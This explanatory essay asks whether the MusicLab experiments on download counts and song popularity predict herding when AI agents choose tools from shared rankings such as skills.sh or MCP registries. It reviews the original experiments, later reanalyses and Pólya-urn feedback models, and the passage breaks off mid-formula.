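# Do the MusicLab results predict herding when many AI agents consult one shared ranking of tools or models?

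## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer, such as reading files, searching the web, sending messages, and writing and running code. It does much of this through tools that other people wrote, and many tools would do a common job equally well. Sometimes a developer picks the tool in advance, and sometimes the agent picks one from a list. A shared ranking is a single ordered list that many agents read before they choose.

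Many rankings include a popularity signal, a count of how often earlier users picked each option. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes MusicLab, a web experiment in which sociologists tested whether showing listeners download counts made the success of unknown songs more unequal and harder to predict. An agent that checks install counts before installing a tool is in much the same position as those listeners. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with language models in place of the listeners, but the models still chose among songs. Whether the MusicLab results also hold for agents choosing tools or models depends on how the agents choose and on what the ranking counts.

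### Agents, tools and registries

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes agents as language models with added memory and access to tools, and a tool as a function that the agent can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself. For example, a language model can draft an email but needs an email tool to send it. Many tools do little more than call an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. A weather service's API, for instance, takes the name of a town and returns a forecast. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools through that standard. Agents can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a procedure such as testing a web page. All of these are tools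 in the broad sense that somebody publishes them and an agent can use one in place of another. Developers face a similar choice when they decide which language model an agent runs on, and an agent may hand part of a job to a different model.

A registry is a public directory from which agents or developers find and install tools. Without one, users would have to find, evaluate and configure each server by hand, according to Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server*. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened a preview of its official registry in September 2025. The registry holds information that makers report about their own servers, and the project invited others to build further registries on top of it. Anthropic lists ratings and usage statistics among the possible additions, so these further registries can include popularity signals even if the official one has none. ClawHub, the public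 registry for the agent software OpenClaw, already tracks stars and downloads "to improve ranking and visibility", according to OpenClaw.

### How an agent comes to choose

Tools are chosen at two points. One is installation, when the agent or its user searches a registry, reads a short list and picks from it. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) includes a test task of this kind, in which the agent must search ClawHub for security skills, return the top five by download count and install the three most relevant.

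The other moment comes when the agent calls a tool it already has. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) describes the steps. The application the user talks to, called the host, asks every connected server for a list of its tools. It passes their names, descriptions and parameters (the fields each tool accepts) to the language model along with the user's request. The model selects a tool and fills in the fields, and the host runs it. The model doesn't receive the tool's code at any point in the selection. Li and colleagues counted 169 entries named "send_email" in a collection of 367,174 MCP tools, and a model facing several of them would have only their descriptions and parameters to go by.

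When a catalogue of tools is long, an agent needs to search it before choosing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns developers that the definitions of 50 tools can fill 10,000 to 20,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads) and that models select tools less accurately when given more than 30 to 50. Its software therefore withholds the definitions at first and lets the agent search a catalogue of up to 10,000 tools. The search matches the agent's query against names and descriptions, and by default it loads up to five of the most relevant tools.

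Popularity plays no part in either of these accounts of the call. Download counts matter earlier, at installation. An agent can call only what someone has installed, so a ranking that shapes what gets installed limits every later choice.

### Three routes to one option

Suppose that 1,000 agents need a weather tool and 900 of them choose the same one. They may share a prior, a preference from training that they hold before they see any ranking. This is plausible because, as Stein points out, many agents run on the same underlying models. They may instead have all read the same fixed cue, such as an alphabetical list or a published benchmark table. Even a list whose order means nothing can have this effect if the agents have a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. The remaining possibility is a feedback loop, in which each installation raises the tool's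 count, the higher count moves the tool up the ranking, and the next agent is then more likely to install it.

A snapshot of the 900 agents can't distinguish between a shared prior, a fixed cue and a feedback loop. Running the same market several times from zero can. Each run is a world with its own counts. A shared prior produces the same winner in every world, and so does a fixed cue if the list order stays the same. Only a feedback loop can make different tools win in different worlds.

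Suppose each of 1,000 agents picks tool A with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A's share then has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. Chance differences among the first few agents average out, and A finishes close to 60% in all the worlds. In a feedback loop, the probability depends on earlier choices. An accidental lead among the first ten agents changes the eleventh agent's probability of picking A, so the lead can grow.

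MusicLab tested only the feedback loop. Salganik and colleagues used unknown songs by unknown bands, started every count at zero, ran eight worlds side by side, and compared them with an independent condition in which listeners couldn't see other people's choices. Evidence that most agents use one tool therefore doesn't confirm MusicLab's results, because a shared prior would produce the same pattern even if no agent saw another's choice. Hashemi and colleagues make a similar distinction in the research on language models. In many conformity experiments, the researchers themselves supply a majority opinion and record whether the model follows it. This measures social influence, but influence need not lead to a cascade unless the agents' own choices produce the signal that later agents see.

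The routes can also combine. A preference from training may give a tool its first hundred installations, and a popularity ranking may then turn that small lead into a large one.

Herding means choosing an option because others chose it, beyond what one's own judgment would support. It does not require a feedback loop. For example, an agent that follows last year's download figures is herding, even though its choice has no effect on later agents. A cascade is a run of choices in which early picks steer most later ones, so later choosers must be able to see what earlier ones chose.

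Economists use narrower definitions. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) define a herd as everyone behaving alike from some point on, and an information cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice is the same whatever that person privately knows. In their example, three people decide in turn whether to adopt something, each with one private hint about its worth. Ann's hint is good and she adopts. Bob adopts too. Carol's hint is bad, but it cancels Ann's good one, and Bob's hint was probably good since he adopted, so Carol adopts against her own hint. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about what she knew. Everyone after her is in the same position and also adopts, so they may all be wrong even though each reasoned correctly. Salganik and colleagues described the behaviour in MusicLab as "reminiscent of (but not identical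 to)" such cascades. The theory they had in mind concerns choices between two options, while their listeners had 48 songs to choose from.

### What a ranking counts, and whether it moves

A popularity ranking orders options by how many users chose them, and a performance ranking orders them by how well they did on some test. Either kind can be live, meaning that somebody keeps its figures up to date, or fixed, like a table in a published paper.

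The clearest live popularity ranking for agents is skills.sh, a directory of skills that the web-hosting company Vercel runs and orders by install count. According to the site's *Privacy* page, the installer sends Vercel a record with the names of the skill and the agent when it adds a skill, and Vercel computes the leaderboard from these records. Vercel also publishes *find-skills*, a skill for finding other skills. It instructs the agent to check the leaderboard before searching further, to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs, and to be cautious with those under 100. The agent then shows the user the install count and offers to install the skill. If the user accepts, the count that the next agent reads can go up by one.

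That is a complete feedback loop, but a loose one, because the user makes the final decision, Vercel collects install records only from users who opt in, and the agent must also consider who published the skill. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* calls the site "a leaderboard, not a registry" because the skills stay in their publishers' own repositories, but the site still functions as a registry for an agent looking for a tool.

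Performance rankings of tools also exist. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry on Amazon's cloud where agents can look up and call other agents. Each listed agent has evaluation scores, and the system records new ones after every round of tests. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines benchmarks of coding, scientific reasoning and other work into one score for each model.

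| Ranking | Example for tools | Example for models |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity, live | The leaderboard of skills.sh | A model-hosting site's list in order of downloads |
| Popularity, fixed | Install figures that Vercel typed into the text of *find-skills* | Last month's most-downloaded models, copied into an agent's settings |
| Performance, live | The evaluation scores in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* | A benchmark site that adds scores as new models come out |
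| Performance, fixed | A table of test results in a published comparison of tools | One version of the Intelligence Index, such as the one that Hashemi and colleagues used |

Of these, only the live popularity ranking has the structure of MusicLab. A live performance score changes when the tool changes or somebody alters the test, but new installations do not directly affect it. Popularity may still raise the score indirectly, if popular tools attract more bug reports and maintainers and so improve. That effect would be slower, and the resulting lead would reflect a real improvement in the tool.

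### When MusicLab should carry over

For the analogy to hold, the ranking has to respond to the agents' choices. Many lists don't. For example, the search that Anthropic documents for its subregistry looks for a string of letters in a server's name, and installations don't affect the result. Even a ranking based on live counts responds weakly once the counts are large. MusicLab's songs all began with zero downloads, so a handful of downloads could reorder the list, whereas *find-skills* cites collections with more than 100,000 installs per skill. If the analogy holds anywhere, it should hold best for new kinds of tools that have no established leader.

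Herding also requires choosers to give weight to the ranking. An agent that follows *find-skills* does so because it is instructed to. An agent that relies on Anthropic's tool search has no popularity figure to consider, judging by the documentation.

A further condition is that quality is hard to judge beforehand, because a chooser who can see which option is best has little reason to consult the crowd. Judging quality may be harder for agents than it was for MusicLab's listeners, who heard a song before deciding whether to download it, because a model picks a tool from its description. *From Language to Action* (2026) describes developers and agents using trial and error to search a large, noisy pool of MCP servers, many of them invalid or incompatible. An agent can install a tool, test it and drop it, but skills.sh computes its ranking from install records, so installing a skill counts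 in its favor even if the agent then drops it.

Agents are least likely to meet the condition that choosers' own judgments vary. If 1,000 copies of one model all prefer tool A, A leads from the first choice in every world, and the loop only enlarges a lead that anyone could have predicted by asking one copy. The installation count is also less informative. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that each person's private hint is independent of the others', given the truth, which makes a predecessor's choice informative. Ten thousand installations by copies of one model may amount to one opinion, repeated. Some variety remains because users word their requests differently, developers build on different models, and language models usually generate text with some randomness, but how much remains has to be measured.

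### Four claims

The worry about agents and shared rankings contains four claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The mildest is concentration, where a few options receive most of the choices. Researchers measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all options have equal shares and approaches 1 when a single option receives all the choices. Any of the routes above can produce concentration.

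Unpredictability means that nobody can foresee which options will win. It is measured as the average difference in an option's share between worlds that began alike. This measure is hard to apply to deployed agents because the real market runs only once.

Whether the winners are worse than the alternatives is a separate question. Taste in music has no outside standard, so Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its appeal, meaning its share of downloads in the independent condition. Appeal works less well as a measure for tools, because appeal among copies of one model includes any preference the model has from training, and an appealing tool can still be broken. Unlike songs, though, tools can be checked against an outside standard, such as whether an email sent with the tool arrived.

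The most serious claim is about correlated failure, in which many agents fail at once because they depend on the same thing. If 1,000 agents are spread evenly over 100 tools that each break down independently on one day in a hundred, about ten agents stop working on an average day. If they all use one such tool, all 1,000 stop on about one day in a hundred and none stop on the other days. The average loss is the same, but the second pattern is far harder to cope with. This can happen even when the tool is the best available and everyone expected it to succeed. It can also happen without a shared tool. Stein warns that a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. MusicLab has no counterpart to this, because one listener's poor download did not affect the songs that other people already had.

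## The MusicLab experiments with human listeners

Salganik and colleagues ran MusicLab on a public website between October 2004 and March 2005. Most of the 14,341 participants came from Bolt, a site popular with American teenagers and young adults, and the researchers offered them free music for taking part. The 48 songs, each by a different band, came from a music-hosting site. The researchers removed bands that had toured widely or drawn many visitors, then showed the remaining list to a student radio DJ and Bolt's music editor. Neither recognised any of the bands or songs.

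Each participant saw a menu of bands and song titles. Clicking a title played the song, and the participant had to rate it from one to five stars before deciding whether to download it. No one had to listen to more than one song. According to the supplement Salganik and colleagues published with their results, participants listened to between three and four songs on average, but at least half listened to no more than one.

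The site randomly assigned a fifth of participants (about 1,400) to the independent condition and a tenth (about 700) to each of the eight worlds, where the menu also showed each song's download count in that world. Each participant could raise a song's count only once.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with different participants. In the grid experiment (7,149 people), the menu had three columns of 16 songs, shuffled for each participant so that a song's position did not depend on its popularity. In the list experiment (7,192 people), the menu was a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top. The independent conditions used the same layouts, with the songs shuffled and no download counts.

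### How to measure inequality and unpredictability

Both measures start from market share. Song i's share, mᵢ, is its number of downloads divided by all downloads in its world. If there are S songs, and their shares add up to 1, the Gini coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

The double sum takes the difference in share between every song and every other song, so it counts each pair twice.

Unpredictability compares the same song across worlds. If mᵢⱼ is song i's share in world j, then

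uᵢ = the average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

U = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_S) / S

Eight worlds form 28 pairs, so each uᵢ in MusicLab is an average of 28 differences.

Suppose three songs end with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one world and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in another. In the first world, the three pairs of songs differ by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, for a total of 1.0. Counting each pair twice gives 2.0, and dividing by 2 × 3 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.33. In the second world, the differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the Gini coefficient is 1.2 / 6 = 0.20. Between the worlds, the first and third songs' shares each change by 0.4, and the second song's share stays the same. Unpredictability is the average change, 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27.

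In this example the winner of one world comes last in the other, but U can be well above zero even when the songs finish in the same order in both worlds. If the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in one world and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the other, U is 0.13. A later dispute about MusicLab depends on this property.

The independent condition had only one world, so there was no second world to compare it with. Salganik and colleagues therefore split its 1,400 participants at random into two halves, measured the difference between them, and averaged that difference over 1,000 such splits. Groups of people who choose independently still differ a little by chance, and this average shows by how much.

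### Results

Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the exact Gini coefficients and the listening rates. The researchers made their data public, and Ormerod and Glass (2009), in *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market*, used it to calculate the leading song's share of each market.

| Measure | Grid experiment | List experiment |
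|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent condition | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds with counts | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Winning song's share, independent condition | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Winning song's share, eight worlds with counts | 5.4% to 9.7% | 12.8% to 19.3% |
| Chance that a participant played the current top song (worlds with counts) | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a participant played a song of middling rank (worlds with counts) | about 7% | about 5% |

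An equal split would have given each song 2.1% of the downloads. Downloads were more unequal in all sixteen worlds that showed download counts than in the independent condition of the same experiment, and the least unequal of these worlds in the list experiment was more unequal than any world in the grid experiment. The typical Gini coefficient in these worlds rose from about 0.34 in the grid experiment to about 0.50 in the list experiment. Salganik and Watts compare this rise to the difference in income inequality between France or Spain and Nigeria or Peru. The single-column layout of the list can't explain the rise by itself, because it produced less inequality than the grid in the independent conditions.

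Unpredictability was also higher with counts than without them in both experiments (p < 0.01). Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the list experiment than in the grid experiment, but the evidence for this difference is weaker. Salganik and Watts report a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. The songs with the highest appeal had the least predictable market share, because a good song might take a moderate share or a very large one. Songs of middling appeal varied most in rank. Salganik and Watts conclude that failure is easier to predict than success.

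They also calculated how much a forecaster would gain from knowing every song's appeal. In a typical world of the list experiment, a forecast that gave all 48 songs equal shares would have a total error of 0.77 across all songs, out of a possible 2. Using each song's share in the independent condition as the forecast cuts the error to 0.65, an improvement of only 16%. Some of the remaining error was avoidable, because the counts regularly gave the leading songs larger shares than their appeal alone would have, and the forecast didn't adjust for that.

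*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that in the list experiment one song was the most popular in every world but one. The worlds differed mainly in how far ahead that song finished and in the order of the songs below it. Someone running a registry could likewise have little doubt about which tool will lead but be very unsure whether it will take an eighth of the market or a fifth.

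Early downloads also helped predict the final result. Ormerod and Glass looked for the moment when the average number of downloads per song first exceeded the median by more than 10%, a sign that a few songs were pulling ahead. In four of the eight worlds of the list experiment, the song in sole first place at that moment went on to win. Only about 40 to 60 of roughly 1,000 downloads had occurred by then. They then tested the rule on two MusicLab worlds that they had not used to devise it. The early leader won in one and finished second in the other. The outcome of a MusicLab market was therefore hard to predict before it opened, but an early lead was informative once it was running.

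### False popularity

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether false download counts could make a song popular, using 12,207 participants. They first let real downloads accumulate, then inverted the ranking in two worlds. The most popular of the 48 songs swapped download counts and list positions with the least popular, the second most popular swapped with the 47th, and so on. New participants saw the false counts presented as real, and their own downloads were added to them.

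For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, as songs the researchers had promoted gained downloads and songs they had demoted lost them. But the market as a whole did not settle into the false order, partly because the very best songs recovered in the long run. The inversion also made popularity correspond less closely to appeal, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the ranking led many of them to songs they did not like.

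Van de Rijt reanalysed the same data and stressed that the better songs recovered. The inversion swapped 24 pairs of songs, and in 20 of them it put the less appealing song ahead. In all 20, in both worlds, the better song's share of new downloads was larger than its share of the displayed counts, so the false lead shrank. In the most extreme pair, the former leader started at the bottom of a page that participants had to scroll down. Among the later half of participants, it still beat the former last-placed song by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

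These two accounts are compatible. A bad song with a false lead got more downloads than it would otherwise have had, which is what Salganik and Watts meant by a self-fulfilling prophecy, but too few to keep the lead. The experiment ended while the better songs were still catching up, so it can't show how many would have overtaken their rivals in total downloads.

### A different group of listeners

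Salganik and Watts repeated the list experiment with people who had taken part in an unrelated web study, to check whether the earlier results depended on teenagers, who may follow one another more readily than adults do. Emails to 13,546 of these people, and the postings that followed, brought in 2,930 participants. The site divided them between an independent condition and two worlds with counts. This group was older and more international, and 38% were women, compared with 74% in the earlier list experiment.

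The new participants also behaved differently. In the worlds with counts, they listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, twice as many as the first group, and downloaded 19% of the songs they heard, compared with 40% for the first group. The two groups' tastes were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.37 between a song's appeal in one group and its appeal in the other.

Even so, inequality in the worlds with counts was about the same as before. Unpredictability was again higher than in the independent condition, but it seems to have been lower than in the first group. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because people who listened to more songs were less likely to miss a good one. The estimate of unpredictability is rough because there were only two worlds, and so only one pair to compare.

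Different songs succeeded with the new listeners. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the original list experiment, but came fifth and sixth in the two new worlds. The songs' average ranks correlated at only 0.52 between the two groups of listeners, although inequality hardly changed. When the layout changed from a grid to a list, inequality rose sharply but average ranks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93). The layout largely determined how unequal the market became, and the audience determined which songs benefited.

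A song's success in one group was almost useless for predicting its success in the other. Using a world from the second group to forecast a world from the first was only 2% better than assuming equal shares, and forecasting in the other direction was 3% worse. Forecasts based on the same group's independent condition were much better, with a 38% improvement over equal shares for the older listeners. If agents resemble the listeners in this respect, a tool's download count in one population of agents would be a worse guide to its prospects in another than a direct test of that other population's preferences.

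### Whether the market corrects itself

It is unclear whether the inverted ranking would have lasted if MusicLab had run for longer. Van de Rijt argues that popularity usually moves back towards appeal, a process called self-correction, and that an inferior option stays ahead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices.

Van de Rijt's example shows how an early lead can fade even when everyone is susceptible to influence. There are two options, and only 15% of people would choose the worse one if left to themselves. By chance, 95% of the early choosers come from that minority. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of them choose the worse option, halfway between 15% and 95%. The crowd's influence has produced a majority for the worse option, but 55% is still below 95%, so the overall share falls as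 the new choices come in. Once the new choosers are as numerous as the early ones, the share that others see is down to 75%, and the next group has less reason to follow it.

To see whether this happened in MusicLab, van de Rijt divided the downloads in each of the 16 original worlds into an earlier and a later half. For each half he calculated the rank correlation between the songs' downloads and their appeal, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. On average it went from about 0.63 to 0.78 in the grid experiment and from about 0.57 to 0.66 in the list experiment. It fell from 0.52 to 0.46 in one world of the list experiment, where the usual winner lost to a song that did not do especially well elsewhere.

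Even people who chose by taste alone would not produce a correlation of 1, because samples of a few hundred downloads contain noise. Van de Rijt therefore set a benchmark by drawing samples of the same size from the independent condition. For the later half, the benchmark was 0.79 in the grid experiment and 0.75 in the list experiment. The grid worlds had practically reached their benchmark, but the list worlds were still about 0.09 below theirs on average. Van de Rijt's description of the correction as "close to completion" therefore fits the grid better than the sorted list.

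He attributes the weak start to early listeners facing 48 unfamiliar titles with no guidance. They tried a few at random and often missed the best ones. Later listeners tried songs that others had downloaded, which tended to be better. On this account, the download counts caused errors at first but later helped correct them.

Salganik and Watts read their own data differently. Inequality and unpredictability had both levelled off by the end of the experiment, and they didn't expect a longer one to change much. They and Van de Rijt disagree partly because they used different measures. Van de Rijt looked at ranks and analysed the later downloads on their own, while Salganik and Watts looked at shares of all downloads since the start. As in the three-song example, shares can differ between worlds even when the ranks agree. Van de Rijt does not dispute that the counts made market shares more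 unequal and less predictable, but he claims that they rarely kept a worse song permanently ahead of a better one.

He found the same pattern in older experiments. In one, participants each saw a ball privately, heard all earlier guesses, and had to guess which of two urns their ball came from. The theory of information cascades predicts that rational people in this situation will copy a wrong majority. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants also guessed wrong, and when 64% were wrong, 57% did. People relied on their own ball more than the theory recommends, which kept the error from sustaining itself.

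None of these experiments had run long enough to settle, so van de Rijt ran a new one with 5,068 paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks. They answered seven questions with two options each, such as which of two song fragments or two environmental proposals they preferred. Without any counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. In the main condition, van de Rijt gave that option a false lead of about 93% to 7%, then let real choices accumulate. The first hundred participants chose it about half the time. Later participants chose it less and less often, and in all seven questions the option preferred without counts eventually took the lead.

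The result differed in a further condition, where each participant saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the software automatically recorded it as the participant's choice. The worse option stayed ahead in two of the seven questions. Van de Rijt concludes that lock-in comes mainly from people being unable to try the alternatives, rather than from their willingness to follow a crowd. MusicLab listeners could always scroll to the bottom of the list, but an agent whose search returns only five tools, selected by popularity, is in a position closer to that of the participants in this condition.

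### Counts or positions

The main criticism of MusicLab is that counts and positions changed together in the list experiment. A song with many downloads showed a high number and also stood at the top, so position bias alone could have favoured it. No condition sorted songs by downloads with the numbers hidden, so the data can't show how much of the extra inequality came from the numbers and how much from the order. The grid experiment avoided this problem by shuffling the menu, which removed any advantage of position. The counts still increased both inequality and unpredictability, though by less than in the list experiment.

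In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) tried to separate the effect of vote counts from that of list position. They showed Mechanical Turk workers a list of 100 science stories and asked them to vote for those they found interesting. One group saw the stories in a random order without vote counts. Other groups saw the counts, with the stories either in a fixed order or sorted by most recent vote.

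From the random lists they estimated how votes would fall if nobody could see the counts. In their model the probability that someone votes for story s in position p is

ρ(s, p) = r_s × v_p

where v_p is the probability that a person looks at position p at all, and r_s is the probability that someone who has looked at the story votes for it. The top position got about five times as much attention as the middle of the list. A story that wins over 20% of the people who look at it would therefore get votes from 20% of participants at the top, but from only about 4% in the middle. Differences in content were of similar size, with r_s about five times as high for the most interesting stories as for the least interesting.

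Hogg and Lerman compared these expected votes with the votes that people cast when they could see the counts. After allowing for content and position, they found that the counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as either one. In an earlier experiment, they had shown that ordering alone could explain much of the inequality and unpredictability that others had attributed to social influence. Seeing the counts also benefited participants, who opened fewer full articles without any loss in the quality of the recommendations.

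It is less clear whether counts change what people like or only what they try. In Hogg and Lerman's experiments, participants who opened a story voted for it 50% of the time without counts and 66% with them. Hogg and Lerman take this as a sign of herding in people's judgments, although some increase would also occur if the counts led people to open better stories. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) reports that Krumme and colleagues reached a different conclusion about MusicLab. They found that counts affected which songs people played, but did not affect whether people downloaded a song once they had heard it. In the original list experiment, participants downloaded 40% of the songs they played in the worlds with counts and 38% in the independent condition, so a large effect at that second stage is unlikely.

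Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, also built a market of science stories. They separately varied how the stories were ranked and whether participants could see other people's ratings, and concluded that social influence does not inherently make a market unpredictable. According to Epstein and colleagues' summary, the ranking contributed more to unpredictability than the visible ratings did. When the researchers ranked stories by quality and also showed the ratings, good stories became "blockbusters". A popularity signal can thus strengthen a good ranking as well as a bad one, and most of the danger comes from ranking by popularity.

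Epstein and colleagues ran their own experiment with computer-generated pictures of imaginary animals, so that nobody could have seen them before. In 16 worlds, 549 people cast 2,370 votes. Half of the worlds listed the pictures in order of votes, and participants could see the vote counts in some of these worlds but not in others. MusicLab lacked this comparison. The other half displayed the pictures together in a cloud. Showing the counts raised the Gini coefficient by 0.08, from about 0.62 in the list worlds without counts. It also raised the average difference in a picture's share between worlds from 0.016 to 0.026.

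The experiment supports the view that visible popularity has an effect beyond position, but it does not isolate the effect of the counts, because popular pictures also appeared larger in the worlds with counts and a large picture attracts attention by itself. The researchers fell well short of the 1,000 participants they had planned for, and they changed their preregistered measure of unpredictability.

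Antenore and colleagues found no social effect in a version of MusicLab that, as Epstein and colleagues describe it, used only ten songs and took place in a supervised computer laboratory. Participants had time to play every song, so they didn't need other people's choices to decide where to start. This fits Krumme and colleagues' finding that the counts affect which songs people try. It also suggests that the ratio of options to trials matters more than whether a count is shown. An agent that tests all ten available tools before choosing would be like these participants, while an agent that installs the first plausible result would be closer to the original MusicLab listeners.

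### What the researchers expected not to carry over

Salganik and colleagues warned that their experiment differed from real cultural markets. It had no marketing, critics or media coverage, and participants could take part only once and could not discuss the songs. The researchers thought these differences made social influence weaker than it is outside the laboratory. The experiment also used a fixed set of 48 songs, whereas real markets continually receive new products and contain far more than anyone could try.

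In their supplement, they predicted that displaying the counts in larger type or adding more songs would increase inequality and unpredictability. They thought it important that there be many more songs than each person plays, a condition the later ten-song experiment did not meet. Showing the names or characteristics of earlier choosers could strengthen or weaken the effect, because people may follow those who resemble them and ignore others. They also expected a different population to choose different winners but produce similar overall inequality and unpredictability. Results from the older participants largely confirmed this, except that unpredictability appeared to fall.

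The researchers also expected that success would have been less unequal but harder to predict if the songs had been closer in quality. A registry that offers many email tools with the same functions would be a market of nearly equal options.

Salganik and Watts were more cautious about the size of the effects than about their direction. They described their three experiments as three data points among all the experiments the design allows, and admitted they could not fully explain why the two groups of listeners differed. They recommended exploring the other possibilities with mathematical models and simulations, and testing the predictions with new experiments. They thought the behaviour they had measured in individual listeners might not carry over even to another experiment.

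## Mathematical models of popularity feedback

MusicLab tested one set of songs in two layouts, and each world ended after about 1,000 downloads. Mathematical models can show what happens when the feedback is stronger, the options differ more in quality, or the market runs for much longer. These models describe a chooser only by the probability of each choice given the counts and the list, so they apply equally to people and programs.

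### The urn model

Suppose two equally good tools, A and B, each start with one installation, and each new agent picks a tool with probability equal to that tool's share of installations so far. The first agent picks A with probability 1/2. If it does, the counts are 2 and 1, and the second agent picks A with probability 2/3. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, because the same rule describes drawing a ball at random from an urn with balls of two colours and putting it back with another ball of the same colour.

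The probability that the first three agents pick A, A and B in that order is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The orders A, B, A and B, A, A are just as likely, so the probability that exactly two of the three agents pick A is 1/4. The probabilities that none, one or all three pick A are also 1/4 each. In general, after n agents, every number of picks for A from 0 to n is equally likely.

A's share eventually settles in each world, at a level uniformly distributed between 0% and 100%. In 40% of worlds, therefore, one of the tools ends with at least 80% of installations. A's share differs by about 33 percentage points, on average, between two worlds. If the agents chose by coin toss, it would finish close to 50% in every world. The feedback favours neither tool, since A's average share over many worlds is still 50%.

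Starting counts strongly affect final market shares. Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, prove that when two products have the same quality and visibility, each product's final share follows a beta distribution whose shape depends on the products' starting weights. If both start with a count of 1, every final share is equally likely. If both start with 100, the final share lies between about 43% and 57% in 95% of worlds. If a new tool starts with one installation and an equally good competitor starts with 99, the new tool ends with more than 5% of the market in fewer than 1% of worlds.

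The urn also assumes that the count updates after every choice. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) describes a variant in which many balls enter at once, all allocated according to the same counts. This delay can weaken the effect of early luck. If the first 100 agents all see counts of 1 and 1, they split roughly evenly. Even if the count then updates after every choice, A's final share lies between about 36% and 64% in 95% of worlds. A registry that refreshed its ranking once a day would have this kind of delay.

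### Stronger and weaker feedback

Agents may respond more or less strongly to counts than the urn model assumes. If A has a installations and B has b, a more general rule is

P(next agent picks A) = aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ)

where r is the strength of the feedback. With counts of 60 and 40, the probability is 0.55 if r = 0.5, 0.60 if r = 1, and 0.69 if r = 2. In the first case A holds 60% of the market but gets only 55% of new choices, so its lead shrinks. In the last case its lead grows.

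*Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018) summarises the proven results for this rule. If r is below 1, the shares even out in the long run. If r is above 1, a single tool gets every new installation from some point on.

To see why the threshold exists, suppose each tool has its own random clock and gains an installation whenever it rings. A tool with n installations waits 1/nʳ on average for its next one. The order of the rings then follows exactly the rule above. If r = 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so a tool gains infinitely many installations in a finite time. Once one tool does so, the other is left with a finite number. If r = 1, the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum is infinite, so neither tool can stop the other from gaining more. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) shows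 that the same test, whether this sum is finite, also applies when the feedback function is itself random.

A tool can stay at the top of a list long after its advantage in market share has become trivial. If r is between 0.5 and 1, the shares approach 50%, yet one tool eventually takes the lead permanently. If r is 0.5 or less, the lead keeps switching between the tools, but the first switch can take a very long time. For r = 0.25, Oliveira's formula implies that doubling both starting counts makes the wait for the first switch about eight times as long.

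*The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) shows that when the feedback exponent is above 1 and a tool holds more than half of a large number of installations, its share will very probably never fall much below that level.

In the extreme case, agents always take the top entry, so they all install the same tool as the first agent. Whether the winner is predictable then depends on how the registry breaks the initial tie. If it breaks the tie at random, the winner changes from world to world, but if it lists tied tools alphabetically, the same tool wins every time. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019) gives an example in which ties always go to the second of two options. The second option wins every run that starts from zero, but if the first option starts one choice ahead, it gets every later choice.

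### When the better tool wins

Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2015), in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*, add quality to this rule. They define quality, q, as the probability that someone who tries a product goes on to take it. The next choice falls on product i with a probability proportional to

vᵢ × qᵢ × (share of i)ʳ

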